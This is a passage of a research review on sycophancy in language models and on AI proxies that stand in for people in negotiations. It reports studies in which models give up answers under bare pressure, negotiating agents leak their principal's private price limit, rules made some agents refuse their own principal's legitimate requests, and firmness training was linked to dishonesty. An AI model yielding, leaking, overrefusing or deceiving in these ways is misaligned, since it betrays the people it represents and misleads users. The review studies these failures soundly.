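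The control shows how many answers would have switched without any objection, which may be most of them. Suppose the proxy accepts the rule in 70% of runs, but the test starts from a rejection. If the second answer were independent of the first, it would switch to "accept" 70% of the time even if nobody objected. In practice, models tend to stick to their earlier answers. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* includes runs that start from a model's less common answer. Across nine models, fresh answers would have differed from that answer 79% of the time. With the earlier answer in the conversation and no objection from the user, the models switched only about 33% of the time.

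When the user stated the opposite opinion, nine of ten models gave up their less common answers more often, by 33 to 77 percentage points. But GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna also dropped about 39% of these answers when the user agreed with them, so some changes are a return to the model's usual answer rather than a concession to the user. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to sample the simulated person's answers before disagreeing with them.

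A reply can disagree and also offer a rival answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the two and finds that, on short factual questions, the rival answer accounts for almost all of the effect. Disagreement and a rival answer are harder to separate when a party can only accept or reject a proposal, because rejecting one answer then implies the other.

A simulated opponent may be a poor substitute for scripted replies, even though those are crude. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), real users pushed back more when an assistant challenged them. The main simulated user, a GPT model, instead disputed what it judged to be wrong. It would therefore apply little pressure in a dispute about values, where neither side has made a factual mistake. GPT-6.1 Sol and the Claude models behaved more like real users.

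### Stating an opinion and challenging an answer

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* provides the most detailed evidence. It applies a test procedure called SycoLens to eleven frontier models in about 760,000 replays. In the main test, each model judged whether the narrator's conduct in 240 short first-person accounts was morally wrong or acceptable. The researchers first collected 21 answers to each account to see how divided the model's answers were. They then replayed one of its answers, followed by one of nine replies.

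Three of the replies stated the opposite opinion with increasing confidence. Three others challenged the answer without naming an alternative, from "Are you sure?" to "I'm certain your answer is not right." The rest were two insults and a statement of support. In one account, the narrator poured water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 called this acceptable in all 21 initial answers and again in the control. After a user said they were fairly confident it was wrong, Sonnet 5 also called it wrong.

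The three opinions largely agreed on which models were easiest to move, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, and so did the three challenges, at 0.88. Between an opinion and a challenge, the average correlation was −0.01. The table shows how much more often four of the models switched than in the control:

| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite view | User doubts that the answer is right |
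|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

Someone who tested only with stated opinions would choose Sonnet 4.6 over Haiku 4.5 and might not notice that a simple expression of doubt shifts both models' answers. The researchers repeated the comparison with paraphrased replies and 80 new accounts, and again found that the models ranked differently under the two kinds of pressure.

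Claude Opus 5's answers did not shift in response to the stated opinion, even on accounts where its own answers were split. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 2 of 24,000 runs that started from its usual answer, both times after "Are you sure?" Current models therefore do not inevitably yield to a bare contradiction.

More confident opinions did not reliably have a greater effect. Compared with the control, Haiku 4.5 switched 36 points more often after a hesitant opinion but only 11 points more often after a certain one. Insults had little effect on most models. Wording mattered more for challenges than for opinions. An earlier wording of the mild challenge changed Sonnet 5's result by 20 points, so a single scripted objection is a weak test of a proxy.

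Pressure had much more effect where a model's initial answers were divided. The effect of the fairly confident opinion was about 40 percentage points larger on accounts where at least 4 of the 21 initial answers differed from the majority than on accounts where all 21 agreed. For the mild challenge, the gap was about 37 points. The opinion moved Sonnet 5 by 92 points on the ten accounts that divided it most. It still moved Sonnet 5 by 17.5 points where all 21 answers had agreed, so unanimous answers don't guarantee a firm stance.

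This matters for agreements because the parties mostly argue about rules they find difficult. An average over mostly easy questions probably understates how often a proxy would give in on the disputed ones.

The format of the second answer also matters. In the results above, the models replied freely and ended with a verdict. When the researchers asked yes-or-no questions instead, the models' rankings under opinions and under challenges were more similar, with a correlation of 0.34 or 0.65 depending on the calculation. But under pressure the models tended to shift towards "no", whether they were asked if the conduct was wrong or if it was acceptable. A proxy under pressure might therefore reject a rule partly because someone asked "Does she accept it?" rather than "Does she reject it?"

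SycoLens measures the models' own verdicts on moral vignettes. No model received a dossier or spoke for a particular person, and each run contained only one line of pressure. The results therefore show how the underlying models react, but a proxy built on one of them could yield to pressure more or less easily.

### Characters and assigned stances

Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, came closer to a proxy's situation by giving the model a position to defend on each of the 100 debate questions in their test, SYCON Bench. The user replies four times with the same sentence of disagreement and a request for a short response. GPT-4o judges at which of the five turns the model first stops defending its position. The average of these turns is the *Turn of Flip*, which is close to 5 for a model that almost never gives way.

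Small models did badly. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.83 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.44, while the largest Qwen and Llama models scored 4.90 and 4.85 and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 4.97. Training as an assistant seems to have made the small models less firm. When Llama 3.1 8B defended the assigned position at first, the version without that training still defended it at the second turn 94% of the time, and the assistant version did so 45% of the time. The largest Qwen model showed no such loss. All of these models are now old. SYCON Bench also has no control in which the conversation continues without disagreement, so some of the flips may have been drift.

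An assigned stance also differs from one that a proxy has inferred. A debating model is told which side to defend. The scientist's proxy has no such instruction and may have rejected the rule on little evidence, so it has less reason to hold that position.

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai tested whether a character's personality affects how readily it agrees with users. They gave 13 small open models 275 invented characters to play, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each model rated the characters' agreeableness with a personality questionnaire and then, in character, answered users who stated an opinion and asked whether the character agreed.

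In nine models, more agreeable characters agreed more often, with correlations of up to 0.87, but the characters on average agreed less than the model did without a character. For Llama 3.1 8B, the agreement score fell from 0.36 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Playing a character can reduce an assistant's readiness to agree, and how much it still agrees depends partly on the character. The test had only one turn, so it could not show whether a character would give up an earlier answer. Agreeable characters may also agree more often because they share more of other people's opinions.

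Other evidence suggests that giving a model a character changes its position more than its susceptibility to pressure. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave five models political characters and asked them to comment on policy news. Some prompts included a user's opinion, a description of the user's political type, or both. Three other models scored the comments from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The choice of character accounted for 11% to 25% of the variance in these scores, but having a character accounted for at most 1.3% of the variance in how far the user's opinion or description moved the model. The test was again single-turn, and the characters were broad types, such as religious conservatives, rather than individuals.

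### Whom a proxy might defer to

An ordinary assistant has one obvious person to please, but a proxy in a negotiation has several. The scientist's proxy might face these pressures:

| Source of pressure | How it reaches the proxy | What yielding could look like |
|---|---|---|
| The operator who runs the system | Standing instructions, such as "help the parties reach agreement" | The proxy accepts because refusal would block a deal |
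| The mediator | Questions, summaries and suggested compromises | It adopts the mediator's account of what she could live with |
| The other parties | Repeated objections, deadlines or threats to leave | It gives up her objection without getting anything for it |
| The scientist | Comments when she checks the proxy's answers | It endorses a flattering account of her views over what she said in the interview |

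The clearest evidence comes from agents that act for one person while talking to another whose interests differ, which Li and Shi (2026) tested in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*. Li works for Pine AI, which sells such agents. In one example, an agent sells a car for someone who is asking $15,000 and will walk away below $11,500. The agent reveals the seller's private minimum of $12,000 when the buyer asks, then agrees to $11,500 when the buyer threatens to leave. Li and Shi treat this as sycophancy towards whoever the agent is talking to. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) similarly suggests that training for agreeableness may explain why negotiating agents concede too early.

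A proxy can be right to refuse an agreement. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), which draws on the law of agency, forbids an agent from committing the person it represents to terms worse than that person's current limit. If no offer falls within the limit, the agent succeeds by making no agreement. A measure based on how often proxies reach consensus would count this as a failure.

A mediator or operator may influence a proxy without stating any view. Fu and colleagues tested 13 models that were not playing characters, and a description of the user's political type alone shifted every model towards the views it associated with that type. The models most sensitive to these descriptions tended to be the least sensitive to stated opinions. Telling a proxy that the mediator works for the company that makes the AI assistant could therefore affect its answer, even if the mediator asks only neutral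 questions.

Evidence that a model defers to the person it simulates is less direct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, placing a matching user profile directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. That profile described the user the model was answering, while a dossier describes the person the model is meant to imitate. These are the same person when the scientist talks to her own proxy. She has the authority to correct the proxy, but its agreement with her is weak evidence that it has understood her.

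To find out whose objections change a proxy's position, a researcher could repeat the same objection word for word, attributing it in turn to the operator, the mediator, a rival party and the scientist. A proxy that yields only to the mediator might look stable when the parties test it themselves, yet still let the mediator decide the result.

### Instructions to hold a position

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to give in. Hong and colleagues compared their ordinary prompt with an instruction to avoid sycophancy and with a prompt that asked the model to reason as someone called Andrew. The Andrew prompt borrows from research on people who think about their problems in the third person. These are some of the debate scores:

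| Model | Ordinary prompt | Told to avoid sycophancy | Reasoning as Andrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 1.32 | 4.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.44 | 1.76 | 4.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.85 | 3.91 | 4.83 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 4.86 | 4.83 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.47 | 4.44 | 4.74 |

The plain instruction lowered the score in nine of the eleven models, though only slightly in two of them. The Andrew prompt raised it in eight, with the largest gains in the small models. This is mildly encouraging for proxies, which also speak as someone else. But Andrew had no biography or opinions that could conflict with the assigned stance, so the result doesn't show whether a proxy would maintain the positions in a real dossier.

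Longer instructions have mixed results too. Li and Shi wrote seven rules for agents, such as treating the other side's urgency as a tactic and keeping to stated positions when the other side repeats itself. They counted leaked secrets, surrendered positions and refusals of legitimate requests as failures. In one set of runs, the rules cut Qwen3-32B's failure rate from 25% to 12% but raised GPT-5-mini's from 44% to 76%. Most of GPT-5-mini's failures were refusals. The rules did not consistently improve results across the nine models that did best overall.

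The rules also led agents to mistake their own principal for the opponent. The agent wrongly refused its principal's requests in nine of a separate set of 12 cases. When the researchers labelled each message as coming from the principal or an outsider, wrong refusals fell to three. A similar label could help a proxy distinguish the scientist's correction from a rival's objection, if the other parties can't forge it.

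Asking the proxy to write down its reasons before anyone objects may do little to help it keep its position. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, a written rationale reduced the effect of the opposing opinion by only 3 percentage points on average, compared with a bare verdict. Much of that reduction remained when the researchers replaced the rationale with text of the same length that claimed careful deliberation but contained no argument. A proxy that keeps its position after giving reasons may therefore not be keeping it because of those reasons.

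### Training for consistency

Another option is to train firmness into the model. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to fix simulated patients who recovered from depression after a few kind words and simulated students who took on whatever learning style the teacher preferred. They had a second model check each line of a simulated person's dialogue against the description of that person. The score for a conversation is

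C = (1/T) Σ J(P, rₜ)

where P is the description, rₜ is the line at turn t, T is the number of turns, and J is 1 if the line is consistent with the description and 0 if not. They then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B to score highly. The score rose by 58.5% for casual conversation partners, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. It also stayed high in longer conversations.

This reward covers only what the description contains. If the scientist's dossier doesn't mention protected files, her proxy could reject the rule at turn 2 and accept it at turn 6, and both lines could score 1. Abdulhai and colleagues also define a measure that compares each line with the earlier ones. Training on that measure would discourage the switch, whichever answer came first. If the first answer was a random draw between two nearly equal options, the training would still teach the proxy to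 defend that answer.

The opposite problem arises when the dossier does contain a position. Suppose the scientist's proxy states her recorded view for three turns of a ten-turn conversation, hears a good argument, and holds a different view for the remaining seven. It scores 0.3, even if it has predicted her accurately. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise justified changes of mind.

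Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way whether or not the prompt contains an irrelevant cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash's own responses as training data. They tested one version that worked on the model's outputs and another that worked on its internal activations, and the two reduced sycophancy equally well. With a proxy, it is hard to decide which cues are irrelevant. The scientist might dismiss a bare objection from a stranger but reconsider if a colleague she trusts raised the same one.

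Later work has found limits to this approach. According to *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026), the training makes models follow cues less without teaching them which cues to follow. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that it can even strengthen sycophancy in models without assistant training, but hardly does so in models with it. This is probably because the models without assistant training were already consistently sycophantic, so rewarding consistency reinforced the sycophancy.

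Training for firmness can also have side effects. Li and Shi cite Anthropic's finding that training exercises in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents contributed to dishonest behaviour in Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8, trained without these exercises, was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. A party to an agreement would want its proxy to be both firm and honest.

### The person's firmness or the model's

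People differ in how easily they give way, so a faithful proxy for a stubborn person should hold out longer than a proxy for an accommodating one. The personality results from Shah and colleagues suggest that some models can express this difference. But Fu and colleagues found that giving a model a character to play hardly affected how far the user could move it, and in SycoLens the models varied from nearly immovable to easily swayed. The same dossier might therefore produce a stubborn scientist on Claude Opus 5 and a compliant one on Claude Haiku 4.5.

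One comparison with real people suggests that proxies can be too firm. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built proxies of 1,001 people from their answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their proxies rated their support for a universal basic income from 0 to 100, wrote an argument for the other side, and rated it again. On average, people moved 6.2 points towards the other side and their proxies moved 2.8. The researchers had suspected that the proxies would be more obedient and change their ratings more than people did.

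The proxies' changes also varied much less than people's, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points compared with 14.8. The two groups received slightly different instructions, and both argued with themselves rather than with an opponent. Still, the person a proxy represents might change their position considerably even when the proxy barely does.

A researcher could separate the two sources of firmness by giving two models the same pair of dossiers. Both dossiers would contain the same opinion about protected files, but one would describe someone who often yields when colleagues object and the other someone who rarely does. If both proxies yield 5% of the time on one model and 40% on the other, their firmness comes from the model. If the accommodating person's proxy yields more often on both models, at rates close to that person's own in real disagreements, the proxy represents the person's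 tendency to yield as well as their opinion. Few dossiers are likely to show how often a person yields, since most surveys and interviews record what someone thinks without anyone arguing back.

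## Telling persuasion from giving in

The objections in most pressure tests contain no reasons, so a proxy has little justification for changing its stance. In real negotiations, people also make arguments. Suppose another party tells the scientist's proxy that the AI assistant will notify the owner whenever it opens a protected file. If the scientist complained in her interview about colleagues reading her files without her knowledge, this assurance might persuade her, and a proxy that still rejected the rule would then misrepresent her.

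A tester therefore has to ask whether this person would have changed their mind, to this extent, on hearing this argument. There are four possible outcomes:

| | The person would have changed their mind | The person would have kept their view |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy changes its stance | Justified change | Capitulation |
| The proxy keeps its stance | Stubbornness | Justified firmness |

"Justified" here means faithful to the person. If a weak argument would have persuaded the scientist, a faithful proxy accepts it too. A theory based on what people would agree to with full information would have to correct for this separately.

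A proxy can move in the right direction but too far. If an argument would raise the scientist's rating of the rule from 20 to 35 out of 100, she would still reject the rule, so a proxy that goes from 20 to 70 has given in. Proxies can also move too little, as they did in Peng and colleagues' experiment on universal basic income.

A flip count can't distinguish these outcomes. Suppose two proxies are each given 100 arguments, 40 of which would persuade the scientist. One proxy changes its stance on exactly those 40. The other changes on 10 of them and on 30 that would not have persuaded her. Both flip 40% of the time, but the second proxy misrepresents her in 60 cases. A proxy that never changes has a flip rate of zero and misrepresents her in 40 cases.

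### Scoring pressure and evidence separately

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation that distinguishes persuasion from giving in by AI assistants. A simulated user sends five messages and adapts the pressure to the assistant's replies. A judge model then scores the whole conversation against ten rules. Two of these are that insistence, distress or status alone should not change a supported position, and that relevant new facts or reasoning should.

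In one example, a team lead believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the assistant replies that the missed deadline doesn't prove intent. If the team lead then simply asks the assistant to take their side, it should hold its position, because changing it would be capitulation. The assistant should change its position if the team lead produces a verified message in which the colleague admits missing the deadline on purpose, and it would be stubborn to refuse.

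Pulipaka and colleagues also tested flip counting on 55 conversations in which the user supplies valid new evidence. They ran these conversations with GPT-5.6 Luna and applied the scoring method of SYCON Bench, the debate test with the repeated sentence of disagreement. This method recorded a flip in 25 conversations, but the *FIGS* judge found no fault in 14 of those, because Luna had revised its position in response to the evidence. The judge did find fault with nine of the 30 conversations without a flip, in which Luna had accommodated the user throughout without changing sides. SYCON Bench was not designed for such conversations, so the comparison shows a limit of flip counts in general.

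In the main evaluation, eight recent models gave way to pressure in 33% of the sycophancy conversations on average. A prompt to prioritise accuracy cut this to 5%. No model broke the rule about new evidence, but this only weakly suggests that the models are open to argument. In the 55 conversations with Luna, its first answer was often already right, so there was nothing to revise. Disputes about values also rarely involve evidence as decisive as a verified admission.

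The accuracy prompt also made the assistants more likely to ignore or misdescribe what users had told them about their feelings and circumstances. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, such failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8% of the conversations that tested for them. A longer prompt that asked for both firmness and warmth prevented most of this increase in the four models it was tried on, though the researchers had tuned it to their own scoring rules. A proxy told to stand firm in a negotiation might also ignore what the other parties say. The scientist can acknowledge that a colleague on a night shift urgently needs a file and still reject the rule, so a tester shouldn't count the acknowledgement as a concession.

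The *FIGS* judge decides whether the evidence warrants a change of mind. But testing a proxy requires knowing whether the evidence would have changed a particular person's mind, which means comparing the proxy with people who heard the same arguments.

### People and models hearing the same arguments

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion with their reasons and mark the replies that change their minds. They paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models then took the role of the poster and judged separately whether each reply had changed their view.

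The models agreed only slightly with the real posters. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half of the replies had succeeded, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time, regardless of the share of "yes" guesses. GPT-5.5 was right about 58.9% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.589 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.178. Random sampling explains little of the disagreement, since seven of the eight models gave the same verdict in at least 86% of comparisons between repeated runs.

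The study's error rates can be converted into the four outcomes. The table does this for two models, one of which also judged the replies as an outside observer who had to predict the poster's reaction:

| Model and role | Justified change | Capitulation | Justified firmness | Stubbornness | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as the poster | 42.0% | 37.6% | 12.4% | 8.0% | 79.6% |
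| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as an observer | 11.8% | 8.6% | 41.4% | 38.2% | 20.4% |
| GLM-4.7, as the poster | 19.1% | 13.4% | 36.6% | 30.9% | 32.5% |

The share of changes ranges from 20% to 80%, but all three rows match the posters between 53% and 56% of the time. Someone who looked only at the share of changes would prefer GLM-4.7 to Gemini in the same role, although GLM-4.7 mostly replaces giving in too easily with being too hard to persuade.

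All eight models were harder to persuade as observers than as the poster. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster is more inclined to accommodate the argument because it faces it directly. Whatever the cause, a proxy told to *be* the scientist and one told to *predict* her could respond very differently to the same argument, and neither instruction is clearly more faithful to her.

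People and models also responded to different features of the replies. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both, but replies that introduced words absent from the post persuaded people more and models less. Confident wording helped only with people. Replies that relied on emotion alone succeeded with 42% of people and 24% of models on average, though only about 1% of replies did this. Combining other appeals with claims of experience or authority worked better on models than on people. A consideration missing from the scientist's dossier might therefore persuade her more than it persuades her proxy, even though hearing new considerations is much of the point of deliberating.

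Whether the post concerned a fact, a value or a policy made no measurable difference. The models also agreed with one another more than with the posters, so agreement among several models is not good evidence of how a person would react.

These results probably understate what a good proxy could do. The models had no information about the posters beyond their posts, and more background might help. Some of the human labels are also unreliable, because a poster may have changed their mind only after a further exchange, which the study counted as a failure of the original reply. The study also didn't measure how well other people could have predicted the posters' reactions.

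### Models debating one another

The evidence conflicts when the arguments come from other models. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models debate 50 opinion questions from international surveys. The models' final choices matched their initial ones 92% to 97% of the time, depending on the group. In their replies, models told to be friendly strongly agreed with the other side 71% to 96% of the time, compared with 10% to 19% for models told to be hostile. Even when Qian secretly told one model to oppose the other's central conclusion, the recipient changed its choice in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

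Stances moved more in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), a study of the conversation patterns that a given model tends to settle into whatever the topic ("attractor states"). Pairs of models debated 20 controversial topics, with one assigned to support a proposal and the other to oppose it. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutrality in either role. In some cases GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it, while Grok kept a strongly supportive stance throughout. Grok also leaned towards support when it had no assigned side, so its apparent firmness may partly reflect its default view.

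The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | Qian | Ko and Geiping |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | The model's own answer | A side assigned by the researchers |
| What stays in the prompt | The models' initial answers | An instruction that the model believes in its side |
| Length of a debate | 4 or 5 turns | 20 turns |
| Measure of stance | Choice from a list of options | Ratings of six statements from 1 to 5 |
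| Models | Mainly GPT-5.6, with Qwen3.8 and Inkling | Mostly older or smaller, such as GPT-4o-mini and Grok 4.1 |

The measure of stance probably explains part of it. A move from "strongly agree" to "agree" changes a rating but may not change which option is chosen. Qian also asked Qwen to rate its earlier position on a seven-point scale. In exchanges where both sides kept disagreeing, its rating averaged 6.74 after neutral filler text and 5.81 after the other model's argument, although it rarely changed its choice. A proxy in a negotiation could weaken in the same way and accept worse terms without changing sides.

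Keeping a model's initial answer in the prompt also seems to make its position more stable. Qwen gave its chosen option a probability of 46% before it had stated an answer and 93% once the answer was in the prompt. In a direct test by Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, about half of the simulated citizens changed sides during a discussion when the prompt didn't restate their starting position. Far fewer did when the prompt restated it in one line, whether the citizens had chosen the position or the researchers had assigned it.

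So assigning the positions is probably not enough to explain why some of them softened in Ko and Geiping's study. Longer debates and older models may also have contributed, but neither study varied these separately.

Neither study used real people's reactions as a standard, so neither can show whether its models were right to keep or change their answers. Qian suggests that models with the same prompt and similar knowledge rarely give each other new information, in which case keeping the same answer could be reasonable.

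Debates on questions with known answers provide a standard for judging changes of answer, though not one specific to the person being simulated. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) studied debates between pairs of models in which one began with the correct answer and the other with a wrong one. In 55% to 86% of these debates, depending on the models and the test, at least one model was wrong at the end. This figure overstates how often the correct model gave in, because some of these pairs still disagreed at the end, but models did sometimes abandon correct answers to agree with their partners.

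### Wrong starting points and wrong changes

A simulated deliberation can misrepresent what people think at the start, and it can then change those views for reasons that would not have moved the real people. Jang and colleagues looked for both problems. They first compared 640 fictional Korean citizens, with realistic demographic profiles and life stories, with two national surveys. On eight policy questions, GPT-6 Sol's simulated groups differed from the real ones by an average of 29 percentage points. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the simulation reversed the difference in 51, reproduced it in 49 and produced a tie in ten.

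The citizens then discussed the questions in groups of six for three rounds. Between 35% and 50% changed sides, and they increasingly responded to what others had said. Persuasion may not explain these changes, because in five of the six models the final split between the two positions was, on average, nearly the same in a control where each citizen saw only its own earlier contributions. Groups in which nobody changed sides also scored higher on two measures of discussion quality, respect and responding to others, than groups in which many did.

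The researchers also simulated a real deliberation. In 2017, a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, Jang and colleagues created 498 simulated panel members from real survey records of age, sex, province, occupation and party. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side:

| | At the start | After reading information | After deliberation | After the control without peers |
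|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

After the information stage, the real panel had become slightly more favourable to construction, while both models' simulated panels had become less favourable. This wrong reaction partly cancelled out the models' initial error, so neither figure differs significantly from the real panel's and both models look accurate at this stage. After the deliberation, all six models had a majority against construction.

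Telling the simulated members what their real counterparts had first answered brought the final results closer to the panel's, mostly because the members took the side they were given. Deference to peers doesn't explain the changes. Every model was less likely to change sides when a counterargument came from another participant than when the same counterargument had no source. When the prompt presented it as the member's own previous statement, 81% to 93% changed sides. A proxy might therefore resist the other parties' arguments but still abandon its position in response to an argument it takes to be its own.

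The simulated deliberation was much shorter than the real one, which lasted three days and included experts and moderators. The organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys. Real panel members may have changed their minds in opposite directions, leaving the total almost unchanged, so the comparison can't show which of the four outcomes any individual's change belongs to.

### Testing without a record of the person's reactions

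Usually nobody has recorded how the person responds to argument. A tester can still find out whether a proxy responds to reasons at all by varying what it hears and keeping everything else the same. In this invented example, two proxies of the scientist both start by rejecting the rule about protected files:

| What the proxy hears | Proxy A then accepts | Proxy B then accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text of the same length | 10% | 10% |
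| "I'm sure you're wrong about this" | 12% | 45% |
| The assistant will *not* notify her when it opens a file | 6% | 46% |
| The assistant will notify her when it opens a file | 50% | 50% |

A test using only the last message would find no difference between the proxies. The other rows show that B gives way to almost any reply, even one that should strengthen the scientist's objection, while A responds to the point she raised in her interview. This makes A the better candidate, but it doesn't show whether the scientist herself would accept the rule after hearing the argument, or how far her view would move.

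A proxy that holds its position needs a similar check, because it may only be repeating what it has already said. The tester can start one run with the stance the dossier supports and another with the opposite stance, then use equally strong arguments against each. If the proxy defends both equally well, its firmness comes from having stated a position and is weak evidence about the scientist. For longer conversations, the tester can also measure how much the proxy changes without hearing anyone else by adding a run in which it sees only its own turns, as in the control Jang and colleagues used.

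Another useful check is to put each argument to the proxy twice, once telling it to answer as the scientist and once telling it to predict her answer. If the results differ as much as Gemini's did in the ChangeMyView study, the tester has a range of possible reactions and no good reason to choose one.

None of these checks replaces evidence about the person. An interviewer who expects the proxy to negotiate could present a few counterarguments to the scientist and record how much each one changes her view. If the interview is already over, the tester can report the argument and the proxy's stance before and after it, and treat any change as a prediction of the scientist's response until she has heard the argument herself.

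## Comparing the simulation with the person's own answers

A proxy's changes of stance would matter less if the person it represents changed sides just as often. People do contradict themselves when an interviewer repeats a question, but some of the simulated people in the ten-day comparison switched sides about twice as often as real ones. Even if the rates were equal, a proxy could still misrepresent the person. Suppose the scientist always rejects the rule about protected files but wavers over whether an AI assistant may read a colleague's calendar, while her proxy wavers over the files and always accepts the calendar rule. The two may change sides equally often, but the proxy's answers never reflect her uncertainty about the calendar and often misreport her firm view on the files.

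A tester therefore has to compare the proxy with the person question by question, and decide what it means when a person gives two different answers to the same question. Political scientists have disagreed about that for sixty years.

### Why people's answers change

*The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many of them changed sides between interviews on issues such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Their answers correlated about as strongly over four years as over two, whereas gradual changes of mind would have made the four-year correlation weaker. Converse proposed that some people had a fixed opinion and the rest had none and answered as if by tossing a coin. If 20 people out of 100 have a fixed opinion and the other 80 choose at random, about 40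 change sides between any two interviews, however far apart.

Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that imprecise questions would produce the same pattern. If everyone has a settled position but vague questions or coarse options introduce a new error each time it is measured, someone who is mildly opposed will sometimes be recorded as supportive. Answers will again be as similar after four years as after two, because the positions never change and the errors are independent of each other.

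Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, supported the measurement explanation by averaging many questions about the same broad area, such as moral issues or the government's role in the economy. The averages were much more stable than the single answers because errors on separate questions partly cancel. However, agreements are mostly about particular rules, and someone can have a stable outlook on the economy without a settled opinion about a particular tax.

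Later work has moved back towards Converse's view. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2018) found that people who knew where the parties stood on an issue had much more stable opinions on it. Everyone had answered the same questions, so bad questions alone could not explain the difference, although informed people may also find the questions easier to understand. The marketing news site PPC Land describes a newer study in which Jenke and King ran nine tests of the measurement explanation on questions from a 2008 election survey. The flip rate stayed at about 23% even with better questions.

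The dispute affects how steady a faithful proxy should be. If the scientist has a settled position that surveys record imprecisely, a proxy that is steadier than her survey answers may represent her well. If she has no settled position, or forms one only when someone asks, that proxy attributes to her an opinion she doesn't hold.

### Splitting an answer into parts

Researchers can measure how much of people's answers is stable without knowing why the rest changes. Benjamin Lauderdale and colleagues divided the variation in Americans' policy opinions into an ideological part, which people's other opinions predict; an idiosyncratic part, which is stable but unrelated to those other opinions; and an unstable part, which includes both measurement error and answers from people without an opinion.

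*Item-Mean Surrogates* applies a similar method to proxies and splits each answer three times. The first separates the item mean, or average answer, from the person's deviation from it. The second separates the stable part of that deviation from noise, which changes when the person answers again. The third divides the stable part into a *person signal*, the person's average deviation across all questions, and a *person-by-item signal*, the part of their deviation specific to this question.

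In this invented example, the scientist and a colleague rate their support for two rules from 0 to 100:

| | Scientist, files | Scientist, calendar | Colleague, files | Colleague, calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item mean | 50 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Person signal | −10 | −10 | +10 | +10 |
| Person-by-item signal | −25 | +25 | +25 | −25 |
| Noise | +5 | −5 | −5 | +5 |
| Answer | 20 | 80 | 80 | 60 |

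The scientist is a little less favourable to such rules than her colleague overall, but she objects strongly to opening files and hardly at all to reading calendars. If both answered again a month later, only the noise would change, and if the noise were reversed, she would give 10 and 90.

A proxy that predicted the item mean for everyone would answer 50, 70, 50 and 70. Its average error would be 20 points, so it would be 80% accurate on a scale where 100% is a perfect match. It would still miss the two people's disagreement over the files, which an agreement between them would have to resolve.

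### How much of the stable part a proxy recovers

Separating stable signal from noise requires people who have answered the same questions twice. The data came from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans who answered more than 500 questions and later repeated some of them, typically after about four weeks. The main analysis covers 49 of the repeated questions. Stable signal made up 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations from the item mean, and noise made up the other 38.8%. The stable part consisted of 54.8 percentage points of person-by-item signal and only 6.4 points of person signal.

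These figures are consistent with both Converse's and Achen's explanations. A stable share of 61% could mean that about 61% of people answer identically each time and the rest answer at random, or that everyone's answers contain some noise. The participants also saw the same wording both times, so the stable part may include lasting reactions to a particular phrase as well as opinions about the subject.

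The team that collected the data supplied the proxies, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini. Each proxy's dossier held the person's other answers but not their answers to the 49 questions. The proxies recovered about a third of the person signal and a tenth of the person-by-item signal. The person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, and not all of it, because the earlier answer also contains noise.

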